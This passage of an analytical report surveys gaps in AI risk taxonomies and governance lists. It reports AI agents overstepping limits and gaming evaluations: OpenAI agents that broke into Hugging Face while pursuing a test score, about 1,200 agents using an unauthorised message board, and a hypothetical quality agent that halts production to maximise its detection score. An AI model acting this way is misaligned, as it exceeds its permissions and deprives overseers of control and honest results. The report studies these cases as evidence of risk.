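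People who take the worst predictions seriously can point out that the argument came before the evidence. Someone who required incidents in 2023 would have left loss of control off the list and been wrong within about three years. The agents did harm without malice while pursuing a test score, and future agents will pursue other goals with greater ability. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". If the harm grows with capability, small failures may be the only evidence available before a large one.

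A sceptic can accept all of those facts but point out that OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and set the agents some unsolvable tasks, and that the resulting break-in gained the agents nothing. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off, and security researchers agree that simple fixes would prevent parts of it. The sceptic can add that attempts to cheat on a test do not show that an AI system would resist being shut down, or that it could succeed. But other executives and researchers told Mills they doubted that companies could anticipate every route an agent might find.

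METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that question was outside the agreed scope of its investigation. Controlled experiments on that question would help more in judging the predicted severity than a longer list of incidents like those already known.

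## What the lists leave out

A risk can be missing from nearly every list, missing from only one family of lists, or listed without any test or duty attached. Only 3% of the documents in the MIT repository mention AI welfare. Environmental damage is on NIST's list but not in the voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A declaration can mention job losses in its preamble without requiring anyone to measure or prevent them.

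If a risk is missing from every list, researchers may have overlooked it or found little to report. If only safety lists omit it, it may fall outside their purpose. If a law names a risk but does nothing about it, lawmakers can't have overlooked it and must have had another reason for not acting.

### Gaps in laws and policies

AGORA is an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents on AI, kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, researchers used a language model to compare more than 1,000 of these documents, as the archive stood in March 2026, with the 24 MIT subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative names the five subdomains that the most documents cover and the five that the fewest cover:

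| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Governance failure's place in the top five is doubtful because the model tends to find too much coverage in documents that use the language of governance. An earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned against relying on that result because the model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough. The bottom five are probably more reliable, since a model that finds too much coverage is unlikely to make a topic look neglected. But the pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models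 with six human reviewers on only six documents, and a fuller validation is still under way.

Most of the documents are also English-language proposals from the US rather than laws in force. The map therefore mainly shows what US lawmakers leave out of their drafts. China's TC260 gave electricity supply and employment their own headings in 2025, so some of these topics are less neglected elsewhere.

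The gap on multi-agent risks may already be closing. OWASP's December 2025 list for AI agents includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. The AGORA snapshot predates the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, so it can't show whether lawmakers responded.

Expert opinion doesn't explain the low coverage of power and the environment. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts still gave five risks an average probability of catastrophe above 10% when they assumed practical efforts to reduce them, and only five. These included environmental harm (12%) and power centralisation (11%). However, the figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters, and people who specialise in that subject may be unusually worried about it.

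A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, looks at risks that documents name without acting on them. Its author scored 21 documents, including the EU's AI Act and several company policies, against 29 risks grouped into eight areas. Across the combinations of document and area, the results were:

| What the document does about the area | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Does not address it | 58% |
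| Mentions it without any specific provision | 30% |
| Sets requirements, guidelines or recommended practices | 10% |
| Adds enforcement, such as audits or penalties | 2% |

Only three or four of the 168 combinations make up the 2%. One person assigned the scores, and some of the 29 entries are safeguards rather than risks, such as "deceptive alignment monitoring" and "crisis coordination mechanisms". A document can address a risk seriously and still lack the particular safeguard the author had in mind, so the table probably overstates how much the documents leave out. The shortage of enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the author gave the top score to any provision backed by enforcement, whether or not it was likely to work.

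### Failures that hurt the employer

Research taxonomies have gaps too. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues started with 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They asked a language model for up to five ways an AI agent could cause trouble in each task, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They then added 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with agents, and extended an existing taxonomy until its categories, now 15, covered every case.

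The team compared these categories with ten earlier classifications, among them AIR 2024, *TASRA* and the MIT repository. The table gives the number of classifications with a full match for eight of the 15:

| Category | Full matches out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 |
| Physical risks | 7 |
| Societal functioning risks | 7 |
| Psychological and social risks | 6 |
| Erroneous actions | 2 |
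| Manipulative behaviour | 2 |
| Operational failures | 0 |
| Strategic failures | 0 |

Eight of the ten classifications omit operational failures, and seven omit strategic failures. Both categories concern damage to the organisation that uses the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a quality-control agent stops production by calling every item defective to maximise its detection score. Most risk lists focus on what AI does to the public, so it would be easy to treat a halted factory as the owner's problem and leave it out. A company that follows ISO's definition of risk, which concerns an organisation's own objectives, would be more likely to include it.

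A second test in the same study suggests that the older lists omit less than the table implies. Twenty-six workers sorted 130 scenarios with three taxonomies and could answer "no good fit". They could place 97.7% of the scenarios in the new taxonomy and 96.9% in the MIT one, a difference of one scenario. But with the MIT taxonomy, they put 52% of the scenarios under one heading, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A manager reading such a broad heading is unlikely to think of a halted factory, even though it would fit there.

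The language model's scenarios had a gap too. None of the 8,356 fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because the team also looked at real incidents. This may be partly because the instructions concerned ordinary job tasks. Still, a company that drafted its list from the scenarios alone would have missed a type of harm that was already in public databases. La Malfa and colleagues also make clear that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how often the harm occurs at work.

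### How risks drop out

Some gaps come from the rules for choosing documents. The MIT review by Slattery and colleagues left out documents not in English, because the team lacked the resources to find and translate them. It also excluded documents about a single sector, a single location, a very specific AI tool or a single category of risk. The team added the single-category rule after registering its plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents.

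These rules are sensible for a study of general lists, but they mean that specialised research can't raise a risk's measured coverage. If researchers published 50 detailed taxonomies of the harms of companion chatbots, none would count. A low percentage in the MIT sample therefore shows that general lists rarely mention a risk, though specialists may still study it.

Authors also prefer risks that someone can measure in a single model, which is why Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* reports the same preference across the 21 documents. Alignment and control, for which AI companies already have tests, had the highest average score, 1.04 out of 3. Economic and systemic risks, which would need action from labour ministries and other public bodies, had the lowest, 0.30. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University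 warns that AI risk management, on its current path, will suit the workflows of large technology companies and the technical experts they employ.

Other risks are missing because the law excludes them. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries and international law already governs armed conflict. A list that takes its categories from the Act will therefore not include AI targeting systems. The AI Incident Database includes a strike on an Iranian school. If a European army carried out a similar strike with a purely military system, the Act would not apply. The MIT taxonomy, which doesn't depend on the Act, includes autonomous weapons.

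The choice of people also matters. People could qualify for the Delphi panel through work in roles such as researcher at an AI lab, official at a government AI agency or analyst at a think tank. The panel judged users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but being harmed by an AI system did not qualify anyone to take part. Bengio and colleagues name 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and none is a trade union. An open call, like the one Abercrombie and colleagues used for their taxonomy, at least allows affected people to volunteer.

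### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are designed for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. DeepMind warned about unsafe reliance on human-like systems in its 2021 list, before these products were widely used. A much more specific warning came in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

Research since then has been mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, some studies link heavy use of companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. They also cite OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which isn't sold as a companion and has roughly 700 million weekly users. In a given week, about 0.15% of users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07%, or about 490,000 people, show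 signs of psychosis or mania.

Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. People with existing mental health problems may use chatbots more, and some would show the same signs without using one. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though they cite research suggesting that chatbots may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

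Governance lists did change. TC260 added a heading on addiction to human-like systems in September 2025. The 2026 Safety Report has a section on human autonomy, which the 2025 edition did not, and a separate box on AI companions. The addition is striking because the 2026 edition cut other topics.

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have no threshold for this harm. The frameworks that California's SB 53 requires don't have to cover it either, because harms that happen to one person at a time fall below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Companies in California still have duties concerning these harms under SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots that the governor signed in October 2025.

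### Data workers

The people who label training data and review disturbing material are a different case, because the evidence about their work is older than most of the lists. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described this workforce in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, but DeepMind's 2021 list left out the workers' conditions. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

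DeepMind researchers' 2023 successor to the taxonomy added a heading for exploitative data sourcing and enrichment, which covers this kind of work. The change fits the test of new evidence fairly well, though it doesn't establish whether the *Time* report or the earlier research prompted it.

The MIT taxonomy has no heading for data workers. Its closest subdomain includes exploitative relationships between workers and employers, but defines them as effects of the widespread use of AI. Data workers do their labelling earlier, while a company is building a system. Only 13% of the risks in the repository arise before deployment, compared with 62% after it. Slattery and colleagues warn that this imbalance could hide dangers that come from development itself.

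Later studies that used or resembled this taxonomy also covered data workers poorly. The Delphi survey covered seven groups. A company that supplies labelled data belongs with the infrastructure providers, a group that also includes owners of data centres. Experts rated that group the least vulnerable of the seven. The rating is reasonable for a cloud computing company, but it doesn't apply to a moderator in Nairobi, for whom the survey had no obvious category. La Malfa and colleagues studied AI at work in detail, but they note that O\*NET focuses on the US and may miss informal work and labour conditions in other countries.

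### Concentrated power

Powerful AI could give a few companies or governments far more control over the economy and politics. The evidence for this comes from trends rather than a single event, such as the enormous cost of computing power and the advantages a company gains from access to the best models. There is also an argument that those in charge will face weaker checks once they no longer need other people's work. Workers can strike and consumers can take their money elsewhere, but both have less power if AI replaces the workers and the money comes from machines instead of consumers.

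Saeri and colleagues found that experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation within five years at 18% on average if current practices continue, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Saeri and colleagues also list it among the risks on which experts disagreed more, because there is no historical record from which to calculate a rate.

The lists have lost topics as well as gained them. The 2025 Safety Report had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition has no heading for concentrated power. A reader could easily miss the change, because a footnote giving examples of dropped topics doesn't mention market concentration, and a foreword by an Indian government minister still includes concentration of power among the topics the report reviews.

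Company policies are even less likely to cover the subject. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* gave Anthropic's policy 2.3 out of 3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, where Google DeepMind's scored zero. The paper argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. This conflict of interest is a plausible explanation for the low scores. Another is that a test of one model can't measure a company's market share.

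The MIT heading also makes coverage of this risk look better than it is. It combines "power centralization" with "unfair distribution of benefits", so a document that mentions only unequal access to AI tools counts as covering both.

### The human rights critique

In their September essay *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the missing headings and also argue that risk taxonomies treat danger as an objective property of AI models, even though people with particular purposes and incentives choose what to name and measure. If the danger is in the model, managing it falls to the companies and technical experts who test models. Much less attention goes to whose rights the company violated, who is accountable and what the victims can claim.

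Suppose a bank's AI system refuses loans to one ethnic group more often than others. A typical risk list would lead the bank to measure the gap and reduce it. A rights-based approach would also cover who must answer to the applicants already refused, and how those applicants can get the decision corrected. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, discusses this problem, including how hard it is to identify what caused a violation and the lack of effective remedies.

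One of Domino and Weedon's examples is the Hugging Face break-in. News reports described a "rogue" agent, although METR detailed several human decisions that contributed to the attack and left OpenAI's governance outside the scope of its investigation. This supports their point about responsibility. The break-in fits less well with their description of the catastrophes that dominate the debate as "imagined", since it happened and was a small version of something safety researchers had predicted.

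Other groups make similar complaints. ICAAD (2025), a human rights organisation working with the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, found that most harm taxonomies and incident databases don't explicitly connect AI harms to rights violations, and proposed a framework that links specific harms to ten rights. MAP-AI, a project on public participation in AI governance, called for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance in an open letter that 80 organisations and individuals endorsed in October 2026. All 80 signed the same text, so their agreement is better treated as support for the idea than as 80 separate findings about the lists.

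The critique also applies to how lists divide people into groups. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) argues from a study of 5,300 incident reports that risk assessments usually treat characteristics such as class and skin tone separately, and so miss harms that arise from their combination. Adding the combinations would quickly make a list too long to use. AIR 2024 has 20 protected characteristics, which form 190 pairs. Matching each pair with the taxonomy's three discriminatory activities would add 570 categories to the existing 314.

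The charge that lists ignore rights fits some families of lists better than others. The OECD counts violations of human rights as one of its four groups of harm, and the Delphi survey's severity scale had a column for human and civil rights. The charge fits frontier safety policies better, though one could reply that rights give little guidance on how much to spend on preventing a pandemic that hasn't happened.

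### Good reasons for a short list

Leaving out a serious risk can be the right decision. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 categories because more would have overburdened the experts, who already had to rate each one for seven groups and 14 industries. A company that tests every new model for 50 dangers will probably test for each less thoroughly than one that tests for five. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on frontier risks, where they thought careful analysis was especially valuable because so much is uncertain, and left other topics to other bodies.

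This defence holds only if somebody else covers what a list leaves out. Bias is covered elsewhere, since it is among the most common headings on other lists and many countries had laws against discrimination long before they had any on AI. The defence is weaker for concentrated power, because the subject is rare in the AGORA documents and economic risks had the lowest average score in the forum post. However, both studies looked only at documents about AI. Competition authorities can already block mergers and penalise companies that abuse a monopoly, but these authorities have much less power over a government that uses AI to escape the usual checks on its authority.
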